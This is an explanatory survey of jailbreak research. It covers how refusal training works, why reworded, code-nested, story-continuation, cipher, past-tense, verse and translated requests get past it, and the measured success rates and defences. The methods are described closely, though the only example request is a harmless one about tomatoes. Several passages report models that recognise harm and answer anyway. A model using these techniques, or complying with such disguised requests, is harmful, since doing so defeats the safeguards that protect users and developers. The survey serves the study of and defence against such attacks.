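# Jailbreaks by rewriting, code, text continuation and translation: what they show about safety training

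## How chat models learn to refuse and why a jailbreak can work

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. To turn one into a chat model, its developer trains it to answer users' messages and to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks take technical skill, but for many, a user only has to reword the request, put it inside a piece of code or an unfinished story, or translate it. A model that declined the plain version may answer the new one. Because the request keeps its meaning while its form changes, these failures help show what the model learned when it learned to refuse.

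### From predicting text to declining requests

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token given the ones before it. The only goal at this stage is good prediction. The resulting base model will continue a recipe with more recipe and a Python function with more Python, and it may well continue a question with more questions.

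Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can check the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Web pages make up 76% of it, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%. The rest is mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

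Instruction tuning then turns the base model into something that answers. The developer assembles pairs of a request and a good response, and trains the model to reproduce the response. Refusal training by examples is the same procedure with different pairs, in which a polite refusal follows a harmful request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on false refusals (the declining of harmless requests), gives the quantity that training minimises as

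$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{\text{general}} \cup D_{\text{safe}}$$

Here x is the request, y is the target response of n tokens, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each next token. D-general contains the ordinary answers and D-safe contains the refusals, and the model is trained to imitate both in the same way. The formula includes no reason for refusing and no rule for which other requests should be refused, so how the model responds to requests beyond the examples depends on how it generalises.

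Refusal training usually generalises well to plain requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the training mixture is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In Olmo 3's instruction set, 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts, also about 5%, come from three safety collections. One of these is called WildJailbreak, so the developers evidently included more than plainly worded requests.

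Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect on the smaller Olmo 3 model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 3.0%. Much of the base model's other 61% was probably useless text rather than refusals, since *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports near-zero refusal for the base models it covers. The same study found that instruction tuning increased both safety and false refusals.

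Developers then train the model with rewards. The model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A related method, preference tuning, uses pairs of a better and a worse response. For Olmo 3 Instruct, it used 259,922 prompts, about a tenth of them from the safety collections. These later stages do not always make a model safer. Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 3.9% for the final Olmo 3 Instruct model on SORRY-Bench, slightly higher than after instruction tuning. On another test set, AILuminate, the unsafe rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%.

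The results of safety training depend a good deal on what the scoring rule grades. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained its o3 model with a reward that depended on whether the model had correctly refused, essentially a yes-or-no decision about the user's prompt. They call the result brittle, and show o3 fully answering one wording of a technical question while refusing another that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to r = h × s, where h scores how helpful the output is and s how well it keeps to the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets s to zero, which makes the reward zero however helpful the output is. This reward depends more on what the model writes and less on how the user phrases the request, though the model is still trained only on the prompts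 in the training set.

Those prompts cover far less ground than pretraining did. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3's pretraining, about 130 times the 45 billion it gives for all training after the base model. Refusal examples are a small part of the 45 billion. The difference in variety may matter more than the difference in volume. Pretraining text includes program files, all sorts of web pages and papers full of typesetting commands, whereas most refusal examples consist of a user's message and a reply that declines. Olmo 3's 99,987 multilingual examples come from a different collection than its safety examples, so its training may have included very few harmful requests in languages other than English.

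### What counts as a jailbreak, and as a success

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack formally. A prompt P asks for something that safety training taught the model to avoid, and the attacker sends a modified prompt P′, hoping to get an on-topic response to P. The attacker can only type ordinary text into a chat window, using the model as its developer released it. They have no access to the weights or training data, and cannot change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or rewrite earlier messages. This definition excludes other attacks that are also called jailbreaks, such as computer searches for nonsense strings that exploit a model's weights, or retraining a model until it stops refusing.

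The usual yardstick is the attack success rate. For n harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

where y is the model's response to the attack on request x, and J is 1 if a judge counts the response as harmful and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, and the choice moves the figure: one automated attack on GPT-4 by Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, scored 71.6% with a keyword list and 58.9% with GPT-4 as judge. The number of tries moves it too. The strongest single attack of Wei and colleagues succeeded on 94% of 32 requests to GPT-4. When they counted a request as lost if any of 28 attacks got through, the rate was 100%. They also labelled responses by whether they were on topic, without grading accuracy, so a success in their tables means that the refusal gave way. Whether the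 user got usable help is a further question.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why such prompts work. One, called competing objectives, is that a chat model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can set these goals against one another. One of their tests told the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase after which a refusal would read oddly. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and an answer is then the most likely continuation. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests (22%). When the researchers changed the opening to just "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%, compared with 3% for the plain requests. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, refused every request in both versions, so a model can resist this kind of prompt.

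Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers more kinds of input than refusal training does. A model can use its abilities on any kind of input it learned to read in pretraining, but it may refuse only in the kinds that refusal training included. The paper's main example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Large models seem to have learned it during pretraining, and their developers had probably never trained them to refuse requests written in it.

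The two ideas differ on what happens as models grow. If the problem is competing objectives, size should not help, because the conflict lies in what training optimises. Wei and colleagues point out that the training objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, included terms that hold the model close to its pretrained behaviour even during safety training. If the problem is mismatched generalization, size can make things worse, because a larger model can understand more kinds of input, and each is a gap until somebody trains for it. The Base64 results fit this second idea, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 because it was less capable. It gave a harmful response to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the input. GPT-4 could follow it and gave a harmful response to 34%. Role-play prompts, however, worked better on GPT-3.5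 Turbo, so some gaps also close as models improve. This evidence comes from a few models from spring 2023 that differ in more than size, so any general claim about scale is still a conjecture.

The two explanations also differ on new kinds of input, such as a file format that did not exist last year. If models learn to read it, mismatched generalization predicts trouble simply because the format is new, and predicts that refusal examples in that format would fix it. Competing objectives gives no reason to expect trouble unless the format also creates pressure to keep writing, but it does allow for failures in plain English, where refusal examples are most plentiful. Results for Claude v1.3 hint at how well such a fix works. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role play, and it refused all the role-play attacks (and even a harmless control request in the same format),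 but each of the 32 requests succeeded in some other form.

Researchers still use these two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis about failures that remain poorly understood, and refines it according to which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can withstand one at a time.

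### A model that may not discuss tomatoes

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer trains a model never to discuss tomatoes, using several thousand questions about them in plain English, each paired with a polite refusal.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ran an experiment close to this one in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, training three small models never to write the word "purple". Before training, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of test questions designed to draw it out. After the more effective of two training methods, they avoided it on all of them. The researchers then used the models' weights to search for disruptive strings of characters. With these strings added to the questions, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Such a search goes well beyond ordinary prompting, but a perfect score on familiar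 questions is evidently weak evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar input.

Now take the tomato model. A user asks how to grow tomatoes on a balcony, and it declines, as it has practised.

The user asks instead about growing the red fruit that goes into ketchup. If the model answers, mismatched generalization is the natural explanation, since the new wording adds no pressure to answer. Safety training tied the refusal to a particular word or way of phrasing the request, while the knowledge of what goes into ketchup came from pretraining and applies to more wordings.

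Next the user pastes in a program with a function for listing the steps of tomato growing, and the list is blank. Both explanations fit here, because refusal examples seldom look like program files and the most likely continuation of a half-written file is the missing half. An experimenter therefore couldn't tell from a success with this prompt which explanation was right. They would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by keeping the code but replacing the blank with a direct question about tomatoes, which would greatly weaken the tendency to fill in missing text.

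An unfinished story is a clearer case of competing objectives. A grandmother leads a child into the greenhouse, points at the tomato seedlings and begins to explain what she does with them. The language is plain English and the forbidden word is in full view, but a refusal would make a very strange next sentence. (If refusal training contained no stories at all, mismatched generalization would contribute too.)

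Finally, the user asks the balcony question in Welsh. Mismatched generalization explains well why this can work, because the model learned some Welsh in pretraining but learned to refuse in English. Competing objectives explains little, since the question is still direct and puts no more pressure on the model to answer than the English version did.

### Recognising a request and refusing it

If the model gives sound advice in Welsh, it has recognised that the question is about tomatoes. It may still have failed to recognise that it should decline the question, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. Both failures produce the same text but need different repairs. In the first case, the developer has to widen the range of questions the model recognises as ones it should decline. In the second, the model already recognises the question, and the developer has to strengthen the link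 between that recognition and refusal.

The two explanations do not settle whether a jailbroken model fails to recognize a harmful request or recognizes it and complies anyway. Competing objectives implies some sort of recognition, since a tendency to refuse can hardly be outweighed unless the request has triggered it. Mismatched generalization is compatible with either failure.

One way to find out is to read the responses. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, has a judge mark separately whether a response shows awareness of the hazard and whether it refuses:

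| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Showed awareness of the hazard | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| Showed no awareness | blind refusal | deflection |

This method can miss hazards that a model has recognized, because the model may not write about them and the judge will then mark them as missed. Models that write out their reasoning provide more evidence. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that clearly understand a request is harmful and then reason their way into fulfilling it, so models can knowingly comply, at least after the additional reasoning training these models had received. Other researchers look for separate signals of harm and refusal in a model's internal activity. *HARC* (2026) hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present, and *SpecCloak* (2026) cites earlier findings that suggest the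 same. Evidence has to settle whether a model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and complied anyway, and the answer may differ between a question in Welsh and an unfinished story.

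## Experiments with reworded requests placed inside another task

Attack experiments seldom reveal what a model recognised, but they can show which changes to a prompt matter if researchers vary one thing at a time. Ding and colleagues partly did this in 2023 with ReNeLLM, a program that disguises a request by rewording it and then nesting it inside another task, such as finishing a piece of code. Benchmarks from 2026 still include the method.

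### How the search works

Ding and colleagues treat the attack as a search over possible edits:

$$S^{*} = \underset{S}{\arg\max}\; E\big(M(S(X))\big)$$

X is the harmful request, S is a sequence of edits from a finite list, M is the model under attack, and E is a second model that scores the reply for harm. The best sequence, S*, is the one whose reply scores highest. In practice, the program picks one to six kinds of rewording at random and has GPT-3.5 apply them in a random order. GPT-3.5 also checks that the new wording is still harmful, because a request that has lost its meaning would not test the model under attack. The program then places the reworded request in one of three tasks and sends the result to Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. If GPT-3.5 judges the reply harmful, the search ends. Otherwise the program starts again, up to 20 times, though most searches needed no more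 than three rounds.

The six kinds of rewording are shortening the request, reordering its words, misspelling the sensitive ones, adding meaningless characters, translating a word or two, and switching to slang. The three tasks are completing code, filling in a table and continuing a story. All three appear in training data and leave a blank for the model to fill. Rewording relies mainly on mismatched generalization, while nesting a request in a task, like the half-written program in the tomato example, probably also relies on competing objectives.

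The researchers used 520 harmful requests from a public collection and five main models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion weights). They counted successes in two ways, with a keyword list and with GPT-4 as judge. Compared with the judge, the keyword list gave a higher success rate for GPT-4 but a lower one for Claude 2 (60.0% against 69.6%), so neither method is consistently stricter. The rates below use GPT-4's verdicts. The search for prompts ran only against Claude 2, so the rates for the other models measure how well those prompts transferred.

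### What rewording and nesting each contribute

To see which parts of the method matter, Ding and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that takes a method apart and tests the pieces. It gave these success rates, in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.92 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shortened | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
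| Sensitive words misspelled | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Code nesting alone | 95.4 | 14.8 | 62.3 | 11.4 | 0.58 |
| Code nesting, misspelling added | 90.2 | 37.5 | 85.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Full ReNeLLM | 86.9 | 58.9 | 90.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |

Rewording alone rarely worked, with a best success rate of 1.54%. The researchers tested only two of the six kinds of rewording on their own, so others, such as slang or partial translation, might have done better. Nesting the request in a program file without rewording it was enough for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, which refused much more often.

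The Llama 2 results are the most informative. Neither misspelling nor code nesting reached 1% alone, but together they reached 22.7%, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The model may have refused when a prompt contained either a telltale word or a familiar kind of request, so an attack had to remove both.

The last row of the table uses different techniques from the other rows, and only its prompts went through the search. For Claude 2, the search kept prompts that had worked on that model, so some of the rise from 26.9% to 69.6% must come from this selection. On GPT-3.5 the full method did worse than code nesting alone, so the extra disguise can also make the attack less effective.

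### Six tries at the same request

Ding and colleagues also prepared six prompts for each request and counted the request as lost if any of them worked. On GPT-4 the success rate then rose from 58.9% to 96.0%. Much of this rise is simple arithmetic, since any attack does better with more tries. If each try had succeeded independently with probability 0.589, the chance of at least one success would have been

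$$1-(1-0.589)^6 \approx 0.995$$

If the tries had been independent, two or three of the 520 requests would have gone unanswered. Instead, 21 went unanswered under every variant, so the tries were not independent.

A third of the resistant requests came from the physical harm category, which has only 39 requests. GPT-4 complied with 41.0% of single prompts in that category. If six tries were independent, at least one would succeed for 95.8% of requests, but the actual figure was 82.1%. GPT-4's refusals evidently depended on the subject as well as the wording. For most other subjects, refusing four in ten disguised prompts gave little protection against a user who could try six times.

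### Whether the models recognised the requests

GPT-4 could often classify these prompts as harmful. In a further test, Ding and colleagues asked it only whether each prompt contained anything harmful, and blocked the ones it flagged. This lowered the success rate by 89.4 percentage points, to about 10%. The rate must have started near 100%, so the test used prompts that had already succeeded rather than a fresh sample.

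The researchers do not say which prompts they used here, and this affects what the result means. If they used the same 368 prompts as elsewhere in the paper, which had worked on every model, GPT-4 flagged about nine in ten prompts that it had itself answered. If the prompts had worked only on some other model, GPT-4 both answered and flagged a smaller share. The classifier's question was also broad, covering anything potentially negative or unethical, and the researchers do not report how often the classifier flagged harmless code or stories. Even on the most favourable reading, the result shows only that GPT-4 could recognise the harm when asked to look for it, not that it did so while completing the code.

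GPT-3.5 was much worse at this, cutting the success rate by only 17.7 points when used as a classifier. During the search, it had also checked each new wording before nesting, and the program continued only if GPT-3.5 classified it as harmful. So GPT-3.5 usually recognised harmful requests when they stood alone but missed them when they were placed inside another task. Nesting seems to have hidden the harm from the weaker model but mostly not from the stronger one.

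Ding and colleagues explain the attack in terms of attention, or how a model weighs the words of its input. They scored each word by its gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to the word affect the model's output. In a plain request, the instruction and the harmful verb both scored high. When the request was nested inside another task, the words of that task scored highest. The researchers conclude that the models had begun to prioritize usefulness over safety.

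This evidence covers only three requests. Computing a gradient requires a model's weights, so the scores cannot come from GPT-4 or Claude, whose weights are not public. A more serious gap is that the paper includes no nested prompts that a model refused. If those show the same shift, the shift cannot explain why others worked.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, made this kind of comparison for harmful requests rewritten as poems, using one open model, Qwen3-14B. A simple classifier based on the model's attention patterns could distinguish verse from prose almost perfectly, but within either format it was much worse at predicting which prompts the model would answer. Attention therefore changed with the format but did not closely track whether the model answered. The study used a different attack and model from the ReNeLLM work, and it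 measured attention weights rather than gradients. The researchers also note a long-running dispute over whether such weights explain a model's behaviour. A shift in attention remains a plausible guess about why ReNeLLM works.

### Defences and a retraining test

If the models fail because their priorities are misplaced, a simple defence is to tell them what their priorities are. Ding and colleagues tested this with several standing instructions. When the instruction asked for safe and useful answers, the attacks still succeeded 48.4% of the time on GPT-4. Adding that safety came first cut that rate to 4.9%. With the same addition, the rate was zero on Claude 2 but still 82.1% on GPT-3.5. When the instruction also told the models to check each request for harm before answering, the rate fell to 3.3% on GPT-3.5 and to 1.6% or less on the other four models tested.

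GPT-3.5's result is odd because it had flagged few such prompts when used as a classifier. The longer instruction may have helped it recognize the harm, or it may have made the model refuse anything unusual. The score can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that refused every request would also score zero, the best possible result. Tests with harmless code and tables could have separated them, but Ding and colleagues report no measure of false refusals.

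They also retrained a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights, adding harmful requests nested in code to its training examples, along with the instruction to check for harm. The attack success rate for table filling fell from 100% to zero, although the harmful training examples used code. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the code and table tasks, which both ask for missing entries in a structured document. The success rate for story continuation stayed at 88.1%, so the model had not learned to refuse harmful requests wherever they appear. These results come from one training run on one model, again without a count of false refusals.

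### Questions about the past

Rewording did little without nesting in ReNeLLM, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a rewording that works on its own. They turned each request into a question about the past, so that "How do I grow tomatoes on a balcony?" would become "How did people grow tomatoes on balconies in the 1990s?" GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 20 versions of each of 100 harmful requests, and the attack counted as successful on a request if any version worked.

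As judged by GPT-4, GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. Trying one past-tense version of each request raised this to 57%, and trying 20 raised it to 88%. The rate rose from zero to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from zero to 27% for the small Llama 3 model, which had an extra instruction to be safe. For GPT-4o, the gains largely stopped after about ten tries and 12 requests never succeeded, whereas independent tries with a 57% success rate would have reached practically 100% well before the twentieth. Across the models, success was lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because the past-tense versions still contain words that reveal the subject.

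A question about history differs somewhat from a question about how to do something, and a truthful answer to it may be less useful. The measured success rate on GPT-4o was 65% rather than 88% when the judge was Llama 3 70B with instructions that required specific details. Future-tense questions help show whether the past tense matters or whether any rewording would work. With 20 tries, they succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success against Claude therefore depended mostly on the past tense itself, whereas GPT-4o was vulnerable to both tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal examples may contain more requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Such questions usually are more innocent, so a model has some reason to answer them more freely.

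They then tested whether training could close the gap. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. The mixture also contained ordinary conversations, in varying proportions:

| Share of refusals in the training mixture | Past-tense success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
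| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to harmful requests outside the training set, as mismatched generalization predicts. However, at the 5% share, the model also refused 22 of 100 harmless requests on nearby topics. The paper does not report how often the model refused harmless questions about history, where one would expect the most such refusals.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, complied with 84% and 78% of requests, respectively. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows users a summary of it. In successful attacks, the summary often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. This is better evidence that the model recognized the possible harm than a separate classifier can give, because it comes from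 the same reply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the answers were vaguer than those a full jailbreak would produce. Filters that OpenAI had placed in front of the models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried a more drastic change of style. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies counted as unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano to none. The study gives no results for plain-prose versions of these poems, so it doesn't show how much the verse contributed to the 62%.

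A larger experiment supplies the comparison. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, turned the 1,200 prompts of the AILuminate test set into verse, using one fixed instruction and five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the prose to 43.1% for the verse. The averages for each company differ enormously:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
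| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, was slightly safer when requests were in verse than in prose (0.6% against 2.3%), so "universal" is too strong a word for the effect. The effect is large for most of the companies' models and small for those of two companies, and whatever those two do differently seems to work on poems too.

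Bisconti and colleagues note that smaller models from the same company often refused more, perhaps because they could not work out the request in the poem. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 complied with 0%, 5% and 10% of the handwritten poems, but there were only 20 poems, so each difference is a single poem. The converted prompts are better evidence of the pattern, with rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%. The pattern does not hold for every company, since Google's three models hardly differed and the smaller of Meta's two complied more often than the larger.

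Other limits concern how the researchers made and judged the material. One model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all 1,200 converted poems from one instruction. It was also one of three open models that voted on whether each reply was unsafe, and all three were among the 25 models under test. People labelled 600 of the replies and mostly agreed with the vote. A reply counted as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it gave no usable detail. The study was still a preprint without peer review when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed it that December.

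Sorokoletova and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the poetry study, later asked which features of a poem lead models to give unsafe answers. They added and removed single devices, such as rhyme, in 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but it had also meant removing the explicit words from the text. Moving explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes, while swapping one neutral word for another had no such effect. They conclude that no single device is responsible and that the effect comes from several irregularities of style and vocabulary combined.

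This agrees with the past-tense results, where requests full of telltale words were the hardest to disguise, and with the Llama 2 results, where misspelling those words mattered once the request was inside code. Refusal seems to depend partly on particular words, even in models that understand the request without them. Other styles may work as well as verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which folktales did slightly better than poems. Bisconti said in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, that poetry was one example of a style that gets past the safeguards.

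### The same methods on newer models

ReNeLLM's success rate varies greatly across newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful requests, with a budget of 80 queries for each. It succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but only 12% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The paper also tested sending each plain request 80 times, which few attack papers do. This succeeded on 11% of requests to GPT-4o and 9% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. Against Claude Sonnet 4, rewording and nesting therefore added only three successes per 100 requests compared with repeating the plain requests. The judge agreed with human labels only 82% of the time on undefended models, so that gain may not be real.

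Claude Sonnet 4 was still vulnerable to other disguised requests. SeqBreak, which disguises the request with a different fixed template, succeeded on 60% of requests within 36 queries, and CodeAttack, which relies on code completion, succeeded on 24%. Anthropic's training may have covered ReNeLLM's three tasks, which had been public since 2023, or similar ones. If so, ReNeLLM's low success rate would show that training protects better against familiar disguises than new ones, much as it did in the retrained Llama 2.

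Average figures can hide such differences. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, at 66.6%. That rate fell to an average of 32.3% when the researchers moved its prompts from one model to another, well below the 51% to 90% that Ding and colleagues got in 2023 by reusing prompts from Claude 2.

Luo and Han left the strongest commercial models out of their main study because they report success rates near zero against them in pilot runs. They credit the companies' extensive internal safety mechanisms, which may include filters around the model as well as refusal training. Smaller models of the same period are less secure. The five attacks selected for later tests succeeded on between 2% and 74% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini when it had no added defences.

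Luo and Han tested guard models, which are separate programs that screen a chat model's input or output. When one of them, WildGuard, screened only the prompts, ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 95% to 72% on GPT-3.5 and from 91% to 60% on Vicuna, an older open model. When it screened each prompt together with the reply, the rates fell to 35% and 38%. WildGuard detected far more of the harm with the reply included because the attack disguises the request but leaves the answer mostly undisguised.

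## Experiments with code and unfinished text

ReNeLLM's three tasks, like the half-written program in the tomato example, rely on a model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue text. In the pretraining data, one step in a list was nearly always followed by another, so pretraining made a refusal at that point very unlikely.

Researchers test this tendency in two ways. They can put unfinished text in the user's message, as Ding and colleagues did, and let the model write the whole reply. They can also write the first words of the reply themselves and have the model continue, which developers call prefilling. Prefilling requires more control than a chat window gives, so it falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak. It lets researchers study whether the model starts to answer separately from what it does once an answer has begun.

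### Requests inside an unfinished program

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusals learned from ordinary language carry over to code. Their method uses a fixed template to turn each request into an unfinished program. One part of the program stores the request, in another the model must write a function that reassembles it, and the last holds an empty list for the steps of the task. The method tries each request only once, whereas ReNeLLM searches repeatedly.

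The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to eight models and used GPT-4 as judge, which agreed with a majority of human raters 95% of the time. They stored the request in three ways, which gave these success rates:

| Model | Whole sentence | Separate words, in order | Separate words, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
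| Claude 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper's main result is a success rate above 80% on every model. This figure uses the best of the three columns for each model, and no single column reaches 80% for every model.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety generalizes worse the further the input is from ordinary language. The averages fit this, but only Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4 follow the trend at every step. The other five models were less vulnerable to reversed words than to words in order. The researchers attribute this to poor comprehension, since the weaker models often mistook the first word of the request for the whole task. As with GPT-3.5 and Base64, a model that can't follow the input scores as less vulnerable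 without being safer in a useful sense.

The researchers also ranked the three versions by intuition and did not measure how far each was from ordinary language. Reversing the words makes the input unusual, but it also removes the readable sentence that might have triggered a refusal. The best-supported result, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion, is that the strongest models of the time refused most requests written as a readable sentence inside the code and answered most of those they had to reassemble.

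In tests on 50 of the requests, replacing the list of blanks with a comment asking for the steps cut Claude 1's rate from 92% to 42% and Claude 2's from 24% to 10%. In another version, a comment replaced the function that reassembles the request. GPT-4 and Claude 2 often swapped the harmful task for a harmless one, such as listing healthy eating habits, and completed that. A model that makes this swap has very probably recognised the request.

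### The hypothesis about code training

Ren and colleagues suggest that code prompts work because training on code gives models a bias towards completing it, which outweighs their safety training. To test this, they put a harmless sorting program in front of the prompt. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the later GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2, while plain requests with the same program in front still failed every time. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the experiment had no comparison with a matching passage of harmless prose, and extra text of any kind might have had the same effect.

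They also propose that refusals carry over less well to programming languages that are rare in the training data. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation better than the Claude 2 results do. On GPT-4, the rate was 12% for Python, 16% for C++ and 40% for Go, a rarer language. On Claude 2, it was 24% for Python and 74% for Go, but also 72% for C++, which the researchers count among the popular languages.

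Code Llama and Llama 2 allow a more direct comparison, because Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. With the request stored as a sentence, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests to Code Llama and 40% of those to Llama 2 70B. The extra training may have strengthened the model's tendency to complete code or weakened its tendency to refuse. To test these explanations separately, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of code in training and keep everything else the same, which is expensive.

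### Why a cipher has to be familiar

A jailbreak can also fail because its input is too strange. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, which puts requests into an encoding such as Morse code. The prompt explains the encoding and gives three encoded examples of unsafe questions and answers. The model is supposed to reply in the same encoding.

People first checked whether the models could hold a conversation in each code. In samples of 50 English exchanges about crime, GPT-4 gave natural and relevant replies 86% of the time in Morse code, 94% in a Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter along the alphabet) and 100% in ASCII, which gives each character a number. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 48% of the time in ASCII and never in the other two. On the full set of crime questions, GPT-4's replies were unsafe 55.3% of the time in Morse code, 73.4% in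 the Caesar cipher and 68.3% in ASCII.

Yuan and colleagues then invented ciphers, including one that mapped the alphabet at random. These failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt, so the models apparently relied on knowledge of existing ciphers from pretraining. Such knowledge seems necessary for codes that change individual letters, but the researchers cite later work in which models learned invented codes that swap whole words.

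A model's familiarity with an encoding is not enough to make it reply unsafely, though. Claude 2 handled ASCII in 96% of a sample and gave no unsafe replies. On GPT-4, much of the effect came from the unsafe examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, but only to 39.7% in Morse code. When the prompt told GPT-4 it was talking in cipher but was written entirely in plain English, including the unsafe examples, 70.9% of replies were unsafe. CipherChat therefore tests an unusual encoding together with a pattern for the model to continue, and for some encodings the pattern seems to account for most of the effect.

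### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was after pretraining.

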